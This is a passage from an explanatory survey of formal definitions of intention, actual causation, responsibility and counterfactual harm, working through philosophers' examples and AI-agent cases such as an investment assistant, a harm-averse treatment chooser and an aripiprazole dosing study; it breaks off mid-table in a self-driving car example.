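More exactly, an agent intends to affect every variable in a set of outcome variables if two conditions hold. First, when the variables are fixed at the values the action would give them, some alternative has at least as high an expected utility as the action. Second, fixing only some of the variables is never enough to produce this effect. The agent intends the variables to take particular values if those are the best values that the agent thinks the action could produce. A surgeon who performs a risky operation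 therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death.

In their main example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 units of utility to Louis. Sibella's death is worth 0, and going to jail is worth −200. If Louis thinks planting the bomb will kill both of them and carries a 10% chance of jail, its expected utility is 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80.

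| What is fixed in advance | Utility of not planting the bomb | Does Louis still prefer to plant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| Sibella dies | 0 | Yes |
| Rufus dies | 100 | No |

Louis therefore intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's. If each death were worth 50 to him, fixing only one would give not planting the bomb a utility of 50, and he would still plant it. Fixing both would raise that utility to 100. The smallest set that removes his reason to act would then contain both deaths, so he would intend both.

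Courts in England and Wales can treat a side effect as intended if the defendant knew it was almost certain to happen. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, discusses someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. The deaths are a side effect, but this "oblique" intent can be enough for murder. Ashton expects algorithms to do criminal things more often as side effects than as aims. If so, a test that covers only aims would miss most of these crimes.

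In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a different fault: agents can count as intending outcomes they don't believe they can influence. Under their revised definition, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. They also give a version based only on behavior and apply it to language models. This behavioral version matches the one based on beliefs and goals only if the agent reliably chooses the best action, even when circumstances change.

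### The counterfactual NESS test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner kept cause, blameworthiness and intention separate because they did not know how people combine them. Beckers first replaces the definition of cause, then combines cause and knowledge in one definition.

Braham and van Hees's games have no variables between the players' strategies and the outcome, so they cannot represent Suzy's rock arriving before Billy's. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, moved the NESS test into structural causal models, in three steps:

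- *X* = *x* directly NESS-causes *Y* = *y* if both happened and there is a set of other actual events that, whatever values the remaining variables take, guarantees *Y* = *y* together with *X* = *x* but not without it.
- *X* = *x* NESS-causes *Y* = *y* along a path if the variables on that path form a chain of direct NESS causes.
- *X* = *x* is a counterfactual NESS cause, or CNESS cause, if it NESS-causes *Y* = *y* along some path, and there is another value *x′* that would not have NESS-caused *Y* = *y* along that path or any part of it.

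The last step excludes some strange causes. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing keeps her rock from hitting, which lets Billy's rock hit, which breaks the bottle. Each link is a direct NESS cause of the next, so under the plain NESS test, Suzy's not throwing is a cause of the bottle breaking.

The CNESS test avoids this result. When Suzy does not throw, her not throwing is not a CNESS cause, because a throw would have broken the bottle by way of her hit alone, and that route is part of the longer route that includes Billy's hit. When she does throw, her throw is a CNESS cause, because not throwing would have broken the bottle only by a route that includes Billy's hit.

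### A loaded gun that nobody fires

Beckers adapts an example from Halpern and Pearl to argue that Halpern's 2015 definition of cause is unsuitable for judging responsibility. Alice loads Bert's gun, but Bert does not shoot. Carl shoots and kills a prisoner with his own gun. *A*, *B* and *C* equal 1 if Alice loads, Bert shoots and Carl shoots, respectively, and *D* equals 1 if the prisoner dies, so *D* = max(min(*A*, *B*), *C*). Everyone agrees that Alice's loading the gun did not cause the death.

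Now suppose that Carl shoots only if Bert doesn't, so that *C* = 1 − *B*. The actual events are the same as before. But if Alice had not loaded the gun and Bert had pulled the trigger, Carl would not have shot, and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved the prisoner. Under the 2015 definition, Alice's loading the gun is therefore part of a joint cause, together with Bert's not shooting.

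Under the CNESS test, Alice's act is not a cause in either version. Loading Bert's gun could help guarantee the death only if Bert fired it, and he didn't. This verdict seems better for judging responsibility, since Alice should not become answerable for a killing because of when Carl would have shot. Halpern could reply that being part of a cause is a weak status, but he also says that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense, which weakens this reply.

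### A bomb with two switches

The knowledge condition needs its own test cases, because lowering the chance of an outcome and lowering the chance of causing it can require different actions. In Beckers's example, two assassins each control one switch on a bomb with three detonators. Detonator 1 works if switch 1 alone is on, detonator 2 if switch 2 alone is on, and detonator 3 whenever switch 1 is on. Assassin 2 thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Assassin 1 will turn on switch 1.

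| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Probability, given Assassin 2's choice | Working detonators | Did Assassin 2's choice cause an explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 0.4 | 2 | Yes |
| On | On | 0.6 | 3 | No |
| Off | Off | 0.4 | None | No explosion |
| On | Off | 0.6 | 1 and 3 | Yes |

Assassin 2 turns on switch 2, Assassin 1 leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes. Turning on switch 2 raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, and without it there would have been no explosion. But it also lowered the probability that Assassin 2 would cause an explosion, from 0.6 to 0.4. A rule that only required people to minimise their chance of being a cause would excuse him. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome must take priority over the probability of causing it.

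The 0.6 in this argument comes entirely from the last row, where Assassin 2 leaves his switch off. This counts as a cause of the explosion because it lets detonator 1 work, although the bomb would have exploded anyway through detonator 3. If leaving a switch off were never a cause, Assassin 2's chance of causing an explosion by doing so would be 0, and he would be to blame under the rule for turning it on.

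The example's use as an objection to minimising the chance of causing also depends on including the detonators in the model. In a game of the kind Braham and van Hees describe, with no steps between the choices and the outcome, the bomb explodes if either switch is on. Turning on switch 2 is then always a NESS cause and leaving it off never is, so their original account gives the right verdict. However, a model must include intermediate steps to handle preemption.

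### An assassin who is certain that another will shoot

The knowledge condition cannot depend only on the probability of the outcome either. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other would shoot. Neither believed that holding fire would make the victim less likely to die, so δ is 0 for both. If responsibility required raising the outcome's probability, nobody would be responsible for the death. Beckers finds this unacceptable and points out that it could excuse all ten members of a well-trained firing squad.

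Braham and van Hees get the intended result in a similar case with two snipers. Even if one sniper is sure to shoot, the other could have avoided being a cause of the death by not shooting, and is therefore responsible for it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a verdict of this kind in the case of Jones, who poisons Smith without being pressured to, although a man named Black would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If the probabilities make Black certain to succeed, Jones has a blameworthiness of 0 for the death, even though he both caused and intended it. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway, and add that nobody can be certain of such things.

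That last reply helps little, because at 99% certainty the score is still only 0.01. It also fits AI agents poorly, since copies of one program that receive the same inputs may predict each other very well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a related problem in groups, where each fisherman may have very little blameworthiness for the collapse of the fish stock if all of them expect the others to overfish. They suggest scoring the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1, and then dividing that blameworthiness among them, but they leave open how to divide it.

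### Beckers's definition and degree of responsibility

Beckers puts the two probabilities in order. An agent who performs *a* is responsible for an outcome *o* if *a* is a CNESS cause of *o* and, according to the agent's beliefs, there was an alternative *a′* for which one of the following holds:

1. *o* was less likely under *a′* than under *a*.
2. *o* was equally likely under both, but *a′* was less likely than *a* to cause it.

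Assassin 2 in the bomb case is responsible under condition 1, and the assassins who were certain of each other are responsible under condition 2.

Because condition 2 requires exact equality, a small difference in probability can clear an agent of responsibility completely, which seems hard to justify. Suppose a perfect marksman will kill someone unless a second marksman, who hits 99 times out of 100, takes the job. The second marksman can only accept or decline. If he accepts and kills the victim, he has lowered the probability of death from 1 to 0.99, so neither condition holds and he is not responsible. If he were also a perfect shot, he would be responsible.

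The degree of responsibility is 0 for an agent who fails the definition. For anyone else, it is:

*d* = [Pr(*o* given *a*) − Pr(*o* given *a″*)] + α × max(0, Pr(*a* causes *o*) − Pr(*a″* causes *o*))

Of the actions that make the outcome least likely, *a″* is the one least likely to cause it. The number α sets how much the chance of causing the outcome matters, and Beckers does not fix its value. In the bomb case, the first part is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the second is 0, because 0.4 − 0.6 is negative, so *d* is 0.4. Each assassin who was certain of the other has *d* = 0 + α × 1 = α, so how responsible they are depends entirely on the value chosen for α.

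Beckers also compares an assassin who nearly always shoots with one who hardly ever does. Suppose they shoot 90% and 10% of the time, each knows the other's habits, either shot is enough to kill, and both shoot. The reliable assassin expected to make a large difference because the other rarely shoots, so his degree is 0.9 + α, while the unreliable one's is 0.1 + α. If the death had required both shots, the order would be reversed. Psychological experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in 2021 found the same pattern. Participants held the person who acted typically more responsible when either person's act was enough, and the person who acted atypically more responsible when both acts were necessary.

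### Killing and letting die under these rules

A rule based only on the probability of the outcome treats doing and allowing alike. A man who holds a swimmer under water and a man who doesn't throw a life ring each raise the probability of a death from 0 to 1, so each has a δ of 1.

Adjusting for cost does not restore the distinction between killing and letting die. It lowers Bob's score when he lets Tom die to save his own life, but it would lower his score equally if he killed Tom to save his own life, say by taking an organ Bob needed. In both cases Bob would have died if he had acted otherwise, and the formula has no term for how Tom died.

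A rule based on the chance of causing could distinguish between the two swimmers' deaths, but only if omissions are not causes. Braham and van Hees treat an omission as a strategy like any other, so it can be a cause. Beckers proved that every but-for cause is also a CNESS cause. Each man's conduct is a but-for cause of a death, so both men have the same degree of responsibility, 1 + α. The CNESS test does not count Suzy's not throwing as a cause, but only because the bottle would have broken either way.

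Denying that omissions are causes would make the difference in responsibility between the two men too large. The man on the jetty would not meet the causal condition, so he would have no responsibility for a death he could have prevented with almost no effort or risk.

Beckers's condition 2 does matter when the outcome is certain whatever the agent does. An assassin who knows that another will shoot can avoid responsibility by holding fire, since holding fire would not cause the death. Likewise, if the drone could not have prevented the rebels from massacring the refugees, it is responsible for the deaths if it bombs them first, but not if it holds back. This result matches the ordinary distinction between killing and letting others kill, but it holds only when the agent could not have lowered the probability of death.

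### Duties, roles and what an agent should know

None of these accounts has a term for duty. Beckers sets aside a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on a ship and a parent's responsibility for a child's behavior, because neither always depends on what the captain or parent caused. Braham and van Hees also leave out formal roles and offices.

Duties can still influence the analysis through the choice of players. Under Braham and van Hees's test, the Queen's failure to water someone's plant is again a cause of its death, but she is not a player in the game, so they do not assess her conduct. They accept that moral expectations guide this choice and think there is no neutral way to assign responsibility.

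Roles also affect what an agent should have known. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) criticises earlier frameworks for leaving out the knowledge we should expect of agents. This criticism fits Beckers, who uses the agent's own probabilities, better than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who allow other probabilities. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) include this expectation in their rule for dividing responsibility among the companies and people behind an AI agent. A party's share depends on how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm, and is 0 if a reasonably informed actor in that role could not have foreseen it. They measure each party's contribution by removing or neutralising its decisions. This is straightforward for a company that supplied a faulty tool, but harder for one that failed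 to monitor the agent, because removing a failure to act requires deciding what the company should have done.

Applying the knowledge condition to the AI system itself is harder. Ashton notes that people can inspect an algorithm's predictions, unlike a defendant's mind, but that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Such a system has no probabilities to put into these formulas unless someone supplies the ones it should have had.

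Beckers does not define blame. Judging whether an agent is to blame would also require knowing whether the outcome was bad, whether it was worse than what it prevented, and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life is responsible for the loss of the leg, but whether the surgeon harmed the patient depends on what would have happened otherwise.

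## 2022: Harm as a comparison with a default action

Few people would say that the surgeon in the amputation case harmed the patient, who would otherwise have died. The counterfactual comparative account of harm follows the same reasoning and defines an event as harming a person if they would have been better off, on the whole, without it, and as benefiting them if they would have been worse off without it. The legal scholar Craig Purshouse calls this the dominant theory of harm and names Joel Feinberg as its most famous proponent. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it in terms of possible worlds, comparing the person's well-being with their well-being in the closest world where the event does not occur.

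The account does not need a list of conditions that are bad in themselves. A thief who steals half of a lottery winner's prize harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

In 2022, Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a quantity that a program can compute from a structural causal model. They compare what the agent did with a default action, which the person asking about harm must choose. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, had already used work on causation to argue for a contrastive account, in which harm depends on the alternative being considered. A structural model adds a way to calculate how much harm occurred and how much to expect.

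### The formula

Suppose an agent performs action *a* in circumstances *x*, and the outcome is *y*. Compared with a default action *a*₀, the counterfactual harm is:

*h* = Σ Pr(*Y*<sub>*a*₀</sub> = *y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*a*₀, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)), summed over all possible outcomes *y′*.

- *Y*<sub>*a*₀</sub> is the outcome that the default action would have produced.
- Pr(*Y*<sub>*a*₀</sub> = *y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) is the probability that this outcome would have been *y′*, given what actually happened.
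- *U* is the utility of the person affected, which may differ from whatever the agent is trying to achieve.
- The maximum replaces negative differences with zero, so the possibility that the person would have been worse off under the default cannot cancel the possibility that they would have been better off.

Only the probability requires a causal model. To calculate it, one first updates the probabilities of the exogenous variables given the action, the circumstances and the outcome, then intervenes to set the action to *a*₀ and solves the equations for each possible context.

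The formula for benefit, *b*, is the same with the two utilities swapped. To estimate an action's harm before taking it, one averages *h* over its possible outcomes.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues apply this to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Three independent facts about a patient determine what happens:

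- Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

A patient who receives treatment 1 dies only if they are resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient who receives treatment 2 dies only if they are allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, so a system that compares only recovery rates would rank them equally.

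Let utility be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and let the default be no treatment. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 was not robust and would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. Anyone who dies after treatment 2 was allergic, but may or may not have been robust. The chance they would have recovered untreated is still 0.5, so the harm to a patient who dies is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

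The figure is 0.1 rather than 0.2 because half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have died of the disease anyway. The formula counts no harm to them, although the treatment killed them. This is another case of preemption, like the drone that bombs refugees just before they would have been massacred.

The result also depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If only robust patients were allergic, the expected harm would be 0.2, and if no robust patients were, it would be 0. The recovery rates would be the same in every case, so recovery rates from a trial are not enough to determine which figure is right.

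Some philosophers doubt that there is always a right figure for the comparison. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event for a person extremely indeterminate. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a related argument by Adam Wingårdh that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been better off.

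Structural causal models avoid this difficulty by assuming that each context fixes a single outcome for every treatment, so that probabilities express only our ignorance of the context. If an untreated patient's outcome is really a matter of chance, there is no fixed group of patients who would have recovered, so 0.1 cannot be the proportion of patients in it.

### Choosing the default action

A doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 and a passer-by with no duty of care both leave a patient untreated, and the patient dies. Richens and colleagues would compare the doctor's conduct with giving treatment 1. The patient's death shows that they were not robust, so treatment 1 would have saved them with probability 0.6, and the doctor's harm is 0.6. For the passer-by, Richens and colleagues choose no treatment as the default. The passer-by's action is then the same as the default, so the harm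 is 0, and the passer-by has only failed to benefit the patient.

This matches the ordinary distinction between a doctor's neglect and a stranger's. Both people did the same thing with the same result, and the difference comes entirely from what each was supposed to do. The formula therefore has a term for duty, the default action, which the definitions of responsibility lacked. The equations don't determine that action, so someone must specify it before calculating harm.

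A duty does not always determine the default. If guidelines call for treatment 2 and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to it, taking the recommended treatment as the default would make the harm 0. Richens and colleagues say that someone who asks whether the treatment harmed the patient usually wants a comparison with no treatment, which gives a harm above 0. They do not offer a general rule for choosing the default. In their view, "Was it harmful?", like "Was it effective?", is incomplete without a stated comparison.

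### Benefit minus harm

Richens and colleagues proved that benefit and harm together account for the whole difference in expected utility between an action and the default:

E[*U* | *a*] − E[*U* | *a*₀] = E[*b* | *a*] − E[*h* | *a*]

This holds because, in each possible case, the person is either better off than under the default, which counts as benefit, or worse off, which counts as harm. Subtracting the harm from the benefit therefore gives the original difference. The figures for the two treatments are below.

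| Action | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Treatment 2 saves more of the patients who would otherwise have died, but it kills some who would have lived without it. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the treatments, because it accepts any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit.

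To make an agent avoid harm, they subtract a penalty from the utility it maximises:

*V* = *U* − λ*h*

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. When λ is 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. When λ is positive, it accepts one more unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of benefit.

Treatment 2 now has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ. If treatment 1 were unavailable, the agent would still prefer treatment 2 to no treatment for any λ below 3, because the expected benefit is four times the expected harm. The theory gives no rule for choosing λ.

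Li, Wu and Shi (2026) adapt this approach to a series of decisions in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their penalty is based mainly on how often an action leaves someone worse off than a reference action would have. In their example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the rate of harm to a quarter.

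*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) limits harm instead of penalising it. It considers software that advises human experts, takes the expert working alone as the baseline, and keeps the average harm to the expert's accuracy below a level the user chooses.

### The assistant that cancels an investment

Penalising harm can lead to very different choices from penalising risk. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply her stake by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever she would have earned, or cancel the investment and return her $80.

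An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

The usual remedy in finance is to subtract a penalty for risk, so the assistant maximises the mean return minus λ times the variance. The clever trade leaves the variance at 100² = 10,000, so with λ = 0.004 it scores 110 − 40 = 70. Cancelling has no variance and scores 80. Multiplying the investment by 1.25, the best multiple, scores 62.5, so the assistant cancels. No value of λ makes it choose the clever trade, although that trade leaves Alice $10 better off whatever the market does. When λ is below about 0.0031 the assistant enlarges the investment, and above that it cancels.

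The assistant makes this mistake because variance includes losses that the market would have caused anyway. Compared with leaving the investment alone, the clever trade does no harm. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because Alice misses the returns she would have earned in good markets. It also has an expected benefit of about $31, because she avoids losses in bad markets. The $20 difference is how much cancelling lowers her expected return.

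An assistant that penalises harm never cancels. It makes the clever trade only if its harm aversion is above about 11.9; otherwise it multiplies Alice's stake by 20. That gamble has an expected harm of about $158 and an expected benefit of about $2,058, so even an assistant that weighs harm ten times as heavily as benefit would take it. An agent that avoids harm in this sense may still be reckless, since there is a 16% chance that the investment loses money, and Alice would then lose 20 times as much.

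### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

Alice could get the right result without counterfactuals by giving the assistant a bonus for making the clever trade. Richens and colleagues argue that no such fix works in general. They call an objective factual if its score depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Profit, survival time and scores learned from human feedback are all factual objectives.

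They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They say that, for any factual objective, the environment can change so that an agent maximising that objective may choose a strictly harmful action, even if it retrains after the change. An agent that maximises *V* with any positive λ never chooses a strictly harmful action.

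In the example of the two treatments, suppose a designer steers an agent away from treatment 2 by scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. The disease then changes. Half of untreated patients still recover, as do 80% of patients given either treatment. But now everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have recovered untreated, while everyone who dies after treatment 2 would have died anyway. The expected harm is now 0.2 for treatment 1 and 0 for treatment 2. The agent's scores are the same as before because the recovery rates haven't changed, so it continues to choose treatment 1 however long it retrains.

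The general proof uses the same idea. It constructs two environments in which each action has the same outcome rates in both, but the less harmful of two options in one environment is the more harmful in the other. A factual objective must rank the options the same way in both environments, so it fails in at least one.

The theorem assumes that the person cares enough about outcomes that, for the default and two other actions, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of either of the others. This assumption would fail for a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated, but it holds in most situations where an agent has anything to learn.

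The result also rests on a less obvious assumption, that the agent cannot choose the default action. An objective that gives 1 point for the default and 0 for anything else is factual, and it never leads to a strictly harmful choice, because the default has zero harm by definition. The proof excludes this case by restricting the agent to two other options. An agent that always took the default would be useless, but the result therefore concerns agents that have to do something else.

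The definition of "strictly harmful" is also narrow. If treatment 2 had a recovery rate of 80.1%, choosing it would not be strictly harmful, because every alternative would have a lower expected utility. An agent that maximises the patient's expected utility can therefore make a strictly harmful choice only when another action has exactly the same expected utility. The theorem does not cover the harder cases, in which avoiding harm means giving up some benefit.

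The result also does not show how often the environment changes in a way that matters, since the proof constructs a change to defeat each objective. The guarantee for *V* holds only if the agent has the correct causal model of the new environment. In the example of the changed disease, an agent that maximises *V* but sees only recovery rates would not notice the change either. It would need other information, such as a test for the allergy.

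### The aripiprazole study

Richens and colleagues tested the harm penalty on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a curve from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which pooled five clinical trials. The curve predicts how much a daily dose improves a patient's score on a 30-item symptom scale, compared with a placebo. The predicted improvement is largest at 19.3 mg, where it averages 10.4 points.

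Utility in the study is the improvement in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero. Harm is therefore the expected amount by which the drug leaves a patient with worse symptoms than no drug would. With a harm aversion of 100, the optimal dose falls from 19.3 mg to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose can halve the expected harm while reducing the drug's effect by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%.

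These percentages look impressive partly because there was little harm to remove. With the published parameters, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points at 19.3 mg, so even a harm aversion of 100 changes the dose by only 2 mg.

It is also doubtful that the model measures harm to patients at all. Calculating harm requires knowing how much patients differ in their response to the drug. For this, Richens and colleagues used two variances, 0.03 and 0.10, which Crippa and Orsini had reported as the sampling error of their average curve. Sampling error shrinks as researchers run more trials, even if just as many patients do badly on the drug.

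In the five trials, the changes in individual patients' scores had standard deviations of about 18 to 29 points. The harm calculation leaves this variation out, on the assumption that it would be the same with and without the drug. If some of the variation comes from patients responding differently to aripiprazole, the true harm could be much larger than 0.005 points. The study shows how to apply the method, but it is poor evidence of how much harm the drug does.

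The model also ignores side effects. Newer evidence suggests that both doses are higher than most patients need. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Furukawa, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 trials of aripiprazole in adults and found that the drug's effect levels off at 8 to 12 mg a day, although other versions of the paper's model put the plateau anywhere from 10 to 20 mg. If the lower range is right, using better data on the drug's effect would lower the dose by more than the harm penalty did.

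### Two thieves

Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she had not, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the comparative account implies that Alice did not harm him. Philosophers call this the preemption problem and have not agreed on a solution. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a version of the account meant to solve it. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that this version fails when an agent does several things at once.

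Richens and colleagues handle preemption by counting harm only along chosen causal paths. Let *A* be 1 if Alice robs Bob, *E* be 1 if Eve robs him, and *B* be 1 if Bob keeps his clubs. The equations are *E* = 1 − *A* and *B* = min(1 − *A*, 1 − *E*). The default is that Alice does not rob Bob.

| Situation | *A* | *E* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice takes the default, and Eve responds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
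| Alice takes the default, and Eve does what she actually did | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Alice's theft affects Bob both directly and by stopping Eve. The total harm includes both routes, and comparing the first two rows gives a value of 0. The direct harm excludes the route through Eve, so *E* keeps its actual value when *A* changes. Comparing the first and last rows then gives a direct harm of 1.

In general, the analyst chooses which arrows in the model to include. When the action changes to the default, its effects pass along those arrows, while every other arrow carries its actual value. The harm formula then applies as before. Holding Eve's behavior fixed resembles holding Billy's miss fixed under Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause. But under Halpern's definition, it is enough that some set of fixed variables makes the outcome depend on the event, whereas here the analyst has to choose the arrows.

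Another pair of cases shows how much that choice matters. In the first, Bob has $2 and Eve is about to steal all of it. Alice steals $1 first, which puts Bob on his guard and stops Eve. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice can see Bob but cannot reach them, so she shoots him so that he dies without pain.

Both cases have the same equations. Bob's actual utility is 1. It would be 0 if Eve acted and Alice did not, and 2 if neither acted. In both cases, the total harm is 0 and the direct harm is 1. Yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him, and many would deny that she harmed him by shooting him.

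Richens and colleagues match these judgments by using the direct harm for the robbery and the total harm for the shooting. They argue that stopping Eve from torturing Bob should count because that is precisely why Alice fired. This is sensible, but it relies on Alice's purpose, which does not appear in the equations or the formula. They accept that whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which kind of harm is meant.

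They also suggest that designers could make an agent more averse to direct harm than to harm that comes about through other agents' actions. This would put something like the distinction between doing and allowing harm into the agent's objective, but the designers would have to decide in advance which routes count as direct. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern published a rival definition the same year that does not require choosing a route.

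## 2022–2024: Harm as causing someone to fall below a default level

In 2012, the philosopher Ben Bradley argued that the comparative account of harm fails. He used a story in which a heart attack kills Batman a moment before his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him anyway. On the comparative account, the heart attack did not harm Batman, because he would have been no better off without it. Bradley thought the alternatives were no better, so he called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted philosophers to replace it with clearer concepts.

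Beckers and colleagues reply that Batman's death is a case of preemption, like Suzy's rock shattering the bottle, and that definitions of actual causation already handle preemption. They therefore based their definition of harm, published in 2022 and expanded in 2024, on Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause.

### The three conditions

The definition adds three things to a structural causal model. A variable *O* represents the whole outcome for the person. A function *u* gives each outcome a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A default utility *d* sets the level the person must fall below to count as harmed.

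Causes also become contrastive. Having *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x′* causes *O* = *o* rather than *O* = *o′* if *X* = *x* and *O* = *o* actually happened, and setting *X* to *x′* produces *O* = *o′* when some set of other variables (possibly empty) keeps its actual values. As before, *X* must be minimal.

*X* = *x* harms a person if the actual outcome *o* meets two conditions:

- H1: *u*(*o*) < *d*. The outcome is worse than the default utility.
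- H2: For some alternative *x′* and some outcome *o′* with *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o′*), *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x′* caused *O* = *o* rather than *O* = *o′*.

It strictly harms the person if, for the same alternative, a third condition holds:

- H3: *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o″*), where *o″* is the outcome that *x′* would have produced with nothing held fixed. The alternative would not have turned out worse.

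The model of Batman's death has the same form as the model of the two rock-throwers, with the heart attack in place of Suzy's throw and the cannonball in place of Billy's. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so H2 holds. H1 also holds if the default is being alive, and H3 holds because dying from the cannonball would have been no worse than dying from the heart attack. The heart attack therefore strictly harmed Batman, and by the same reasoning the drone harmed the refugees whom the rebels were about to kill.

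Beckers and colleagues say that an event harms someone only if it causes an outcome below the default and there was a better alternative. They add the second condition because the default may be out of reach. For example, if surgery can give a patient only temporary relief, a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of full health but does not harm them.

They also discuss Barney, who has a painful disease. Taking pills A and B would cure him completely, taking only A cures him partially, and anything else leaves him ill. He is misinformed about this and takes only A. If he had not taken A, he would have taken B and stayed ill, so taking A did not harm him, even though it caused a result below the default. Under the same definition, failing to take B did harm him, because taking it with A would have cured him completely.

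### Failing to benefit someone

Bradley's other serious objection to the comparative account was that it confuses harming people with failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the comparative account implies that Batman harmed him.

H2 holds here, because keeping the clubs caused Robin not to have them. But nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect golf clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at his utility without them. H1 then fails, so Batman does not harm Robin. If Batman were instead a professional golfer who had bought Robin, his caddy, clubs at the start of every season, the default would plausibly be Robin's utility *with* the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them.

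Tipping works the same way. A waiter in the United States depends on tips and almost always gets them, so Batman harms him by leaving nothing. Batman would not harm a waiter by leaving nothing in a European country where waiters do not expect tips. All these cases can have the same equations and utilities and differ only in the default.

Whether an outcome counts as harm therefore depends heavily on the default, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it. They see this as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. In one of their examples, a hospital uses an AI system that is more accurate than human doctors overall. The system misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have found the tumor. The hospital argues that using the system was still the best policy, and that one should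 compare the death only with what could have happened under that policy. This can be treated as a dispute about the default, but someone still has to decide which default to use.

Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which values the model's variables can take. In a case from Seana Shiffrin, Veronica saves Betty from drowning by pulling her out of a river, but breaks her arm in the process. If the model's only options are this rescue and no rescue, Veronica does not harm Betty. If the model also includes a rescue without a broken arm, she harms Betty when the default is surviving uninjured, but not when it is drowning. Beckers and colleagues consider drowning a defensible default given Betty's situation.

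### Preventing something worse

The same questions determine whether the self-driving car harmed Bob when it steered into the safety fence. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he is injured by the fence, and 0 if he has the worse injuries from hitting the stationary car.

| What the car does | Hits the fence | Hits the stationary car | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers into the fence (what happened) | Yes | No | 0.5 |
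| Does not intervene | No | Yes | 0 |
| Does not intervene, with "no collision" held fixed | No | No | 1 |
| Warns Bob, if he is right about his driving | No | No | 1 |

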